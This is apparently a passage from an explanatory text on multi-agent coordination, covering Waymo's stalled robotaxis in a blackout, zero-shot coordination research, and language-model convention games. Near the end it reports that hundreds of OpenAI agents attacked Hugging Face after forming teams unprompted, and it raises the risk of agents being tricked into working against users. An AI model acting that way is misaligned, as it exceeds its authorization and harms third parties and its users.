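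A much more serious case began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a *remote assistant*, a person who checks the situation from elsewhere, and waits for confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

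The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had no notable problems in the first few hours. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the company began to recall some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to the depot.

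Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates how often its cars were stuck at dark signals. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, which would be a better measure of the harm.

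According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The Voice of San Francisco reported that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

### Why caution in one car became a blockage

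A self-driving car that asks for help at a confusing junction loses a few seconds but may avoid a crash. Delays stay short across a fleet too, as long as the cars get confused at different times. If each of 829 cars independently needs help 1% of the time, about eight need it at any moment, and the chance that more than 20 do is below 1 in 5,000. Under this assumption, a company that can help 20 cars at once would seem to have plenty of staff.

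A power cut makes the cars' requests arrive together rather than independently, because the cars run the same software and meet the same unusual situation within the same few hours. This is correlated behaviour, like traders selling on the same news, but the cars' shared response is to stop and wait.

Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If requests rise by two thirds, to 25 a minute, the short delay becomes a blockage. The queue grows by five cars a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that few are left to make new requests.

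Waiting cars can also make the problem worse by blocking other cars, as Smith noticed some robotaxis doing in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Clearing them might require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the company treats each car independently. Smith also suggested that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone. This was speculation, but Waymo later told the hearing that it had created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

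Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Each car apparently did what its designers intended, but the decision to wait in a traffic lane is part of that design. Under the industry's scale of automation, a "level 4" car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a lane where a human driver would not.

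The number of assistants also mattered. Waymo had about 70, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and more than 2,500 cars across several cities, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). That is roughly one assistant for every 36 cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told the paper that the federal government should require companies to keep backup assistance for catastrophic failures. Extra assistants would help in a power cut like this one, but not in one that also disabled the mobile network, because the cars could not reach them.

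### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes to address the queue. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead signals spike, so that they can act sooner. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more information, so they send fewer requests. In the example above, reducing requests from 25 to 19 a minute would stop the queue from growing. But the cars then make more decisions on their own at dark junctions, which gives up some of the original rule's caution.

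Both changes depend on recognising a power cut, but other events can also stop many cars at once. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). That November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars blocked flooded junctions. It had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May because one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The San Francisco cars apparently drove too cautiously around water, whereas the San Antonio car had not been cautious enough, and it is unclear whether the software update after the recall contributed to the change.

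As a more general safeguard, a car that gets no answer within a fixed time, whatever the cause, could pull out of the traffic lane while it still has room. Developers could also test this for a whole fleet by simulating hundreds of cars that all need help at once from a limited number of assistants. As with the selling program in the flash crash, testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem.

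### Norms that nobody wrote down

Drivers who arrive at a four-way stop together often settle who goes first by creeping forward or holding back. Norms like these are hard to program because they are not in any rulebook, and a self-driving car that breaks them can confuse people even while it obeys the law.

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to work out such norms from human behaviour. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross the same point. Each starts with 50 points and loses some while speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, the car's player ends with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150. A round lasts about six seconds.

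The game combines the two kinds of problem from the first section. Each player wants to go first, but both prefer going second to a crash. There are two good outcomes, one better for the car and one better for the pedestrian. The players can signal only through their speeds.

The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between 96 people and compared the successful ones with the rest. They found three principles:

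- *Outcome predictability:* it soon becomes clear who will go first. A neural network estimated the probability of each outcome (pedestrian first, car first or collision), and the researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. If all three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, it is 0.57. In the best rounds entropy fell quickly, and in collisions it stayed high until late.
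- *Value alignment:* one player pushes ahead while the other gives way. The researchers expressed each player's regard for the other as an angle, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In good rounds the two angles soon added up to about 90°. When both players raced, the sum was lower, and when both held back, it was higher.
- *Advantage awareness:* the player who is closer or faster usually goes first. When positions and speeds were balanced, the car tended to go first, perhaps because the pedestrian had more to lose in a crash.

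### What the norms added

The researchers first tested five small, fast language models by letting each take over from a human player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements continued. With only a neutral description of the game, four models raised the estimated collision risk above the human level. The fifth, GPT-5.4-Mini, lowered it but was too cautious, going first less often than people did. Instructions that put safety first made all five models too cautious. When the prompt explained the three principles, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick had a lower collision risk than people and went first about as often.

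Language models are too slow to play such a game live, so the researchers trained small programs to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each set of instructions. These programs then played against people. With the norms version, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the neutral-description version, and 43% higher than that of pairs of people. People also scored more themselves when playing with the norms version than with any other version.

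The neutral version was a weak baseline, so the fourfold gain over it is less impressive than it sounds. Compared with the version that put safety first, the norms raised the combined score by only 12%. The comparison with people may also favour the program. The researchers paid participants according to how their own points ranked, so people had little reason to care about the combined score, whereas one of the program's principles was to complement what the other player wanted.

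Programs that copied human behaviour did worse than programs given the principles explicitly. Programs trained only on the best human rounds did worse than those trained on a wider range of rounds, probably because the best rounds contained no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

The most useful result for fleets came from pairing each program with a copy of itself. Without advantage awareness, these identical programs scored much worse, although it had made little difference against recorded human movements. Two copies with the same rule both push ahead or both wait unless their situations differ. It is enough for one to be closer to the crossing, which gives it priority. Random moves freed stuck players in the colouring game, but they are a poor way to decide which car goes first, because a mistake could cause a collision.

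The game differs greatly from a real street. Players used two keys, faced one other person, and lost points instead of getting hurt. They could not make eye contact or wave someone across. The people who played live faced the small copies of the language model, not the model itself. The study took place at a single university in Beijing, so the balance between cars and pedestrians may be different elsewhere, even if the three principles still hold.

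Some local differences lie outside the three principles. In the driving simulations by Hammond and colleagues, both models had learned to pull over for the emergency vehicle, but to opposite sides. Each was predictable to drivers from its own country, and neither had an advantage over the other. Information about which country they were in would have helped, but more consideration for others would not have. A car can use its location to look up written rules, but it has to learn unwritten local habits from the drivers it meets.

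## Training agents to work with partners they have not met

A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar driver has only seconds to adapt to what that driver does. Researchers study this problem, mostly in games, and call it *zero-shot coordination*. Agents that trained separately must work together the first time they meet, without talking or practising beforehand. The usual training method is *self-play*, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself and both copies adjust until they do well together. Self-play has produced programs with superhuman skill at chess, Go and poker, but in cooperative games it often produces agents that work well only with their own copies.

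One reason is that unexpected actions do more harm in a team than in a contest. Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that a program planning for the worst in a two-player contest can only gain from its opponent's mistakes, whereas a teammate's mistake can ruin the result for both. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues give another reason in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). When copies of a program compete, they keep finding new ways to beat each other, so they meet many strategies. When the copies cooperate, nothing pushes them to try anything else once they have found a strategy that works.

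### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. They get a reward of 1 if they both choose the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if they choose different levers. The first nine levers have no labels that the players could use to agree on one.

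Two copies trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1 when both agents pull the same one, because the tenth pays only 0.9. Chance early in training determines which of the nine they choose, so two agents from separate training runs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. An agent that treats the nine levers as interchangeable pulls the tenth and earns 0.9 with any partner that reasons the same way. The 0.9 lever would be the better choice even if only two levers paid 1, because agents choosing between those two at random would earn 0.5 on average.

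*Other-Play*, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, builds this reasoning into the objective. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. If both copies always choose the third lever, the shuffle leaves the second copy's choice in place only one time in nine, so this strategy scores 0.11. No shuffle moves the tenth lever, so choosing it scores 0.9.

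*Cross-play* means testing agents with partners from separate training runs. The table shows the result for two self-play agents that settled on different levers and for two Other-Play agents.

| | Self-play A | Self-play B | Other-Play C | Other-Play D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play A** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Self-play B** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Other-Play C** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Other-Play D** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

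The diagonal gives each agent's score with its own copy. A developer who looked only at the diagonal would choose a self-play agent. The other cells show that A and B cannot work together and that an Other-Play agent scores zero with a self-play agent. Other-Play therefore helps only if the partner's developer uses it or something similar. It also gives agents no way to choose which side of the road to drive on, because both sides earn the same score and there is no third option.

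### From levers to a card game

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and share a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers. The rules treat all five colours alike, so each agent trained with its own random shuffle of the colours. A private code such as "a blue hint means discard your first card" then stops working, because the partner sees a different colour.

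They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random starting points, and paired every agent with every other. In the prediction task in the table, an agent also learns to predict whether its cards are playable.

| Training method | With own copy | With the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
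| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. The prediction task improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play did, and combining the two worked best. Some private codes survived. For example, one Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours does not affect this code because it is the same for every colour.

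Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot, and the Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. This is good evidence for a small study. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a bot's scores with such similar agents are a poor guide to how well it will play with people.

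Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. These are obvious for Hanabi's colours, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding symmetries is computationally hard in general. They instead used a series of agents at increasing levels, each of which learns to play with the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but it worked much better when Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), a program learns which strategies are equivalent, including some that are not simple relabellings.

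### A kitchen for two

Much of the research with human partners uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues introduced for this purpose. Two cooks move around a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and plate and serve the soup. Each soup earns both players 20 points. One kitchen is a narrow ring where both cooks must walk in the same direction. In another, a wall separates the cooks, so neither can make soup alone.

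Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people for each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained one program on each half to imitate the players. A new agent began training in self-play, then gradually played more of its games with one of the imitators. The other imitator stood in for a human in tests. The self-play agents scored far lower with it than with copies of themselves, and the agent that had trained with an imitator scored much higher with it than they did.

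They then recruited 60 people online, and each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with an imitator scored higher than the agents without human data in three kitchens, and about as high as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people adapted to the agents' habits. In the ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, a self-play agent waited at one pot while the person filled the other.

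Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for the improvement. The imitator behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it may have helped simply by exposing the learning agent to more situations, whether or not they resembled human play. They thought this unlikely, but later results have made it more plausible.

### Why half-trained partners help

Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did without recordings of people. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, has three steps:

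1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each separately and from a different random starting point.
2. Save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. This gives 96 partners.
3. Freeze these partners, so that they stop learning, and train a new agent with one of them at random in each game.

Partners trained from different starting points develop different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, and versions saved before training finished represent less skilled players. The partners are frozen, so only the new agent can adapt.

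The next table gives the average number of soups that the new agent and its partner delivered in a game.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Program imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Variety in skill mattered more than the number of partners. Training with four agents in three versions each led to 8.4 deliveries with the imitating program, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 finished agents. Going from 32 agents to 128 raised deliveries only from 10.6 to 10.8.

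Strouse and colleagues also had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each and paid them a bonus of 10 cents per dish. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained with an imitator of people. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though only narrowly over the imitator-trained agent (p = 0.047). People spend much of the game standing still, which a self-play agent rarely encounters in training, while an agent trained with beginners has learned to walk around partners who aren't moving.

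Such an agent can still fail with partners unlike any in its population. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to make tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners differed in skill and habits, but all had learned to maximise the same score. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with a partner that plated and served soup but never fetched an onion. A self-play agent put no onions in the pot over 50 games, while an agent trained with a more deliberately varied population added about five per game.

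### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training a single agent on many kitchen layouts, so that it could not rely on habits that suit only one. Jha and colleagues did this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their agent trained only with itself, but constantly in new kitchens. They excluded the five standard kitchens from training.

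It nevertheless did better in cross-play in those five kitchens than agents that had trained there, including fictitious co-play agents. In 100 new kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents scored zero. Jha and colleagues explain that an agent trained in only one kitchen learns movements, such as going to the third cell from the left, while an agent trained in many has to learn the steps of making soup.

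In a test with 80 people, 40 in each of two difficult kitchens, the many-kitchens agent again outscored fictitious co-play. But it scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict its actions. People still rated the many-kitchens agent as more cooperative and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least. A developer who selected agents by score alone would have rejected the partner that people liked best. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent lost some points by adapting to people who played poorly.

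Extra training in one kitchen raised the agent's cross-play scores there and lowered them in new kitchens. More recent work combines varied kitchens with varied partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compared six methods in tests with 73 people and reports that the combination worked best.

### Does Overcooked test coordination?

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that most failures in the standard kitchens do not come from clashing conventions. An agent may fail because a stranger leaves a plate somewhere unusual and the agent has never seen a kitchen in that state. To test this, they trained ten agents in the usual way and ten more from varied starting states. They collected these states from games between different agents, but each agent still trained only with itself.

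| Kitchen | Usual training: own copy | Usual training: others | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens there was almost no gap, so agents with the usual training already worked well with strangers. Varied starts nearly closed the gap in forced coordination, where a wall separates the cooks. This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, and may partly explain why half-trained partners and varied kitchens help. But in the coordination ring, where the cooks have to choose a direction, 71 points of the original 118-point gap remain. Gessler and colleagues' conclusion that unfamiliar situations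 cause most of the problem is therefore too strong for that kitchen.

Their new version of the game hides information, such as the current recipe, from one of the cooks. The cooks have to communicate through their actions, and in some kitchens they must work out a code during the game. Other-Play helped in some cases, but all the methods they tried did poorly when agents had to create a code with a stranger. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) responds to the same weakness by choosing standard-style kitchens where a cook working alone can achieve little, and by adding teams of three.

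### Language models as strangers

A language model can play a game after reading its rules, without any training in that game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tests whether such models coordinate with each other in a game with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns both players 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward.

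If both players know that "on" means cat, they score 10 points by using the light. Without an agreed meaning, Bob guesses right half the time and they average 0 points. If p is the chance that both use the same code, they average 20p − 10 points by signalling, which is more than the 5 points from removing the wall only when p is above 75%.

The models knew they would play with independently developed partners. Yet in one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat, although it noted that the choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2 decided that the natural meaning was dog. Average scores between different models were well below 5. Some smaller models, such as Qwen3-14B, reliably removed the wall.

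The models did worse when told that their partner was a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. More capable models do not consistently do better. With more time to reason, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

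Hayler and colleagues' remedy is to give all the agents the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. With these principles, the models consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. The approach resembles Other-Play because developers agree in advance on how their agents should reason, not on what to do in any particular game. It also shares Other-Play's limit, since it only works if the other developers adopt the principles.

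Language models also have trouble with the cooking itself. In *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark based on Overcooked, five models that can read images completed between 7.5% and 35% of orders. The same model controlled both cooks, so these scores measure planning, not how well a model works with a stranger.

### When each agent has its own reward

In all these games, both players receive the same score. In a social dilemma, an agent that maximises its own reward will learn to act selfishly even if it predicts its partner perfectly, so better training partners do not solve the dilemma. Designers can address this selfish behaviour by changing the reward.

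Suppose that, in the fishing example from the first section, boat A's reward is its own earnings plus w times boat B's earnings.

| | A fishes lightly | A fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **B fishes lightly** | 3 + 3w | 5 |
| **B fishes heavily** | 5w | 1 + w |

With w = 0, A cares only about itself and fishes heavily. With w = 1, it cares about the total and fishes lightly whatever B does (a total of 6 instead of 5 if B fishes lightly, and 5 instead of 2 if B fishes heavily). With w = 0.5 for both boats, A does best by fishing heavily if B fishes lightly (5 instead of 4.5), and lightly if B fishes heavily (2.5 instead of 1.5). In the two stable outcomes, one boat takes 5 and the other gets nothing. Moderate concern for others can lead to one boat exploiting the other instead of both overfishing.

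Another option is to penalise unequal results. If a boat loses half a point of reward for every point it earns above the other, fishing heavily beside a light fisher brings only 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 from fishing lightly. Fishing lightly beside a heavy fisher still brings 0, which is less than the 1 from fishing heavily. Both boats fishing lightly is now an equilibrium, but both fishing heavily remains one too, so the dilemma has become a coordination problem. Strouse and colleagues suggest giving agents a tendency towards fair outcomes, and cite a 2018 study by Hughes and others in which an aversion to inequality improved cooperation.

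Many experiments give every agent the group's total reward. *CoDreamer* (2024) does this in four games, including one about mining and two about cooking. Sharing the reward removes the conflict between agents but makes learning harder, because in a group of 100 fishing boats, each boat's own catch is only about 1% of its reward. One designer must also set every agent's reward, which is rarely possible when agents act for different users. And a boat that has learned to always fish lightly earns nothing alongside a selfish stranger.

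Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, checks how agents cope with such strangers. A group of agents trains in a game, then some of them play it again in a new social situation, often alongside bots they have never met. The score measures how well the trained agents do. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know the physical environment, so the test isolates how they respond to the new social situation. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes the original version, which had about 85 test scenarios. Its designers thought that solving them would require an understanding of trust, forgiveness, reciprocity and deception. *CoDreamer* used the games without these tests, so its good results concern only familiar partners with a shared reward.

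### OpenAI's agents and their colleagues

OpenAI has also begun to train its language models in groups. Its researcher Noam Brown discussed this in interviews in September 2026, which the newsletter Understanding AI summarised. The models sometimes train in environments with other agents, where they can message each other and are encouraged to achieve goals together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He credited the improvement since then mainly to more general and powerful models, and gave few details of the training.

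OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Brown gave most of the credit to the underlying model and less than 10% to the use of many agents. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not run the comparison.

Other evidence suggests that large groups mainly save time. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 model gained most from going from one agent to ten. Within two hours, a group of 100 did far better than groups of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates the loss from agents getting in each other's way with an exponent λ, where n agents do the work of n^λ agents that never interfere with each other. For groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, he puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7,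 so 100 agents would do the work of 10 to 25. In a paper by researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley, however, teams scored higher on some benchmarks than single agents that had plenty of time, and only a team completed one of the tasks. The tests covered few tasks, so it is unclear how often teams can do something that one agent cannot.

Training agents to cooperate also has risks. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after dividing themselves into teams without being told to. Understanding AI asks what will happen when agents like these meet unfamiliar agents on the internet, and whether the unfamiliar agents could trick them into working against their users. It gives no example of this, but the concern follows from how agents learn. If every message in training comes from an agent with the same goal, an agent gains nothing by checking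 who sent it. Developers could add deceptive agents to the training group, much as Strouse and colleagues added unskilled ones, but an agent that learned to distrust every message would lose much of the benefit of working in a group.

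## How groups of language models settle on conventions

Hayler and colleagues paired language models with strangers for a single meeting, and the models disagreed about whether a light meant "cat" or "dog". Agents that meet repeatedly can settle such a question without anyone deciding it, much as drivers come to use the same side of the road. Researchers study this process with games in which an answer becomes better than the others only when other players start choosing it.

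### The naming game

In the *naming game*, players meet in pairs. Each chooses a name without knowing the other's choice, and both gain if the names match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each group consisted of 24 copies of one model: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

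At each step, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the letters and points from its last five meetings. The instructions described a game between two players and did not mention a group. The program also shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every meeting, so that no letter had the advantage of always being listed first.

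Two agents that pick at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so most early meetings failed. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, then one quickly took over. With every model except Llama 2, the whole group used the same letter by about the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from 26 letters. Larger groups needed more meetings in total, but about the same number per agent.

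### Where the group's preference comes from

Some letters won much more often than others, so the groups did not treat them as interchangeable. The favourites differed between models. With the whole alphabet available, groups always settled on A, because single agents already preferred it. In other cases, groups had favourites even though single agents showed no preference in their first choice.

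Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in Llama 3.1 using only two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, the model picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. In its second meeting, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time if the first meeting had produced a match, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. An overall preference appeared only in the third meeting, as the table shows.

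| The agent's last two meetings | Its next choice |
|---|---|
| Chose M and met Q, then chose Q and met M | M in 84.8% of cases |
| Chose Q and met M, then chose M and met Q | Q in 45.1% of cases |
| Matched on Q, then chose Q and met M | M in 93.6% of cases |
| Matched on M, then chose M and met Q | Q in 84.1% of cases |

The first two rows describe the same experience with the letters swapped, as do the last two. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage in both rows of each pair. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the agents chose M 56.3% of the time. These choices then entered other agents' memories, so choosing M produced a match more often, and the small preference grew until every agent used M.

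Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can have a bias that its members lack, which is true of the members' first choices. But the table comes from testing one model on invented histories, so a developer can find the source of the bias without running a group. Such a test would still not show how strongly the group amplifies the bias. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's preference, create a new one or overturn it, and that the effect changes nonlinearly with group size. A test with ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a thousand would behave. City St George's, the London university where some of the researchers work, says that "bias" here means a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group chooses, not a departure from human values.

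### How a stubborn minority takes over

Once a group has a convention, an agent that deviates loses points. To test how stable the convention is, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter and then introduced *committed* agents, which always chose the other letter. The committed agents converted the whole group only if their number exceeded a threshold, called the *critical mass*.

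A simplified calculation shows why the threshold is sharp. Suppose every ordinary agent uses the letter that most of its last five partners used, and each agent has five new meetings per period. The table gives the new letter's share of all choices for two sizes of committed group.

| Period | 15% committed | 20% committed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 18.9% | 31.0% |
| 8 | 19.6% | 48.6% |
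| 12 | 19.8% | 99% |

In the first period, only the committed agents use the new letter. By chance, some ordinary agents meet several of them and switch, which makes the new letter more common in the next period. With 15% committed, these conversions soon level off, but with 20%, each round of conversions leads to a larger one. The threshold under this rule is about 17%.

The size of the committed group needed to replace a letter depends heavily on how easily the other agents give it up. If they switched after a single partner used the new letter, one committed agent would eventually be enough, but if they switched only after five such partners in a row, the committed group would have to be 80% of the population.

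In the experiments, the critical mass, or the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 (16 agents in 24). A laboratory experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%. For a given model, overturning the letter that the group tends to favour took more committed agents than overturning the other one. Llama 3.1 groups that began with the less favoured letter switched without any committed agents. Percentages from such small groups are coarse, since each agent in a group of 24 counts for more than 4%. According to *Indirect tipping* (2026), the critical mass approaches a predictable share as groups grow.

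### Do the models just remember the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that these conventions were spontaneous. They objected that the program running the game made later matches more likely, because after a match it reduced an agent's list of names to the one that had matched. They also argued that the models may have read about such games in their training text, so an agent could be reproducing the known finding that players usually converge on one name.

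To test the second objection, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the rules reminded them of, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge, but the models were less reliable on this question. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the game with unusual symbols would not help, and that a convincing test needs a game the models have never seen.

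Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the rule for matched names is a standard part of the game. It works within a pair and treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why a whole group favours one letter. They also asked several models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. The models advised keeping the first letter that matched forever, but following this advice would make agreement in a group harder, because different pairs start by matching on different letters.

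The agents' recorded choices support the reply. After one match and one mismatch, Llama 3.1 abandoned the successful letter in 84% to 94% of cases, contrary to the advice the models give when prompted. Knowledge of published research also doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 leaves an established convention without any pressure, or why the critical mass differs so much between models. Barrie and Törnberg's case is stronger against the basic finding that groups converge. Convergence is weak evidence that language models form conventions for the same reasons people do, since their training text includes the advice to repeat a success, which accounts for much of the effect.

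The dispute matters most to researchers who want to use language models as stand-ins for people. A developer who deploys 200 agents has to deal with the convention they form, whether it comes from their training text or their interactions. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students reach the equilibrium of such games more often than other people do, so prior knowledge can shape human conventions too.

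### Following the majority

In the naming game, agents only know what their own recent partners did. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; revised version in *Science Advances*, 2026) let each agent see what everyone else had chosen. Half the agents in a group began with one meaningless option and half with the other. A program picked one agent at a time, gave it a list of all the other agents with their current options, and asked it to choose which option to support. The agents had no memory, received no points and had no reason to prefer either option.

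Most models tended to choose the more popular option. De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula described nine of the ten models they tested:

chance of choosing the first option = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × m))

- m is the first option's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. It runs from −1 to 1.
- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.
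- β is the *majority force*, which measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it always joins the larger side.

In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. If β is 1.5, the next agent chooses the larger side with a probability of ½ × (1 + tanh(0.3)), or about 65%. Since this is more than 60%, the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.8, the probability is about 58%, so the majority tends to shrink.

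A small lead tends to grow if β is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. If every agent chose again with these probabilities, the expected new lead would be tanh(β × m), which is almost exactly β × m when the lead is small. Each round therefore multiplies a small lead by about β, just as each round multiplied the booksellers' prices by a fixed factor. Physicists use this formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and heat disturbs the alignment.

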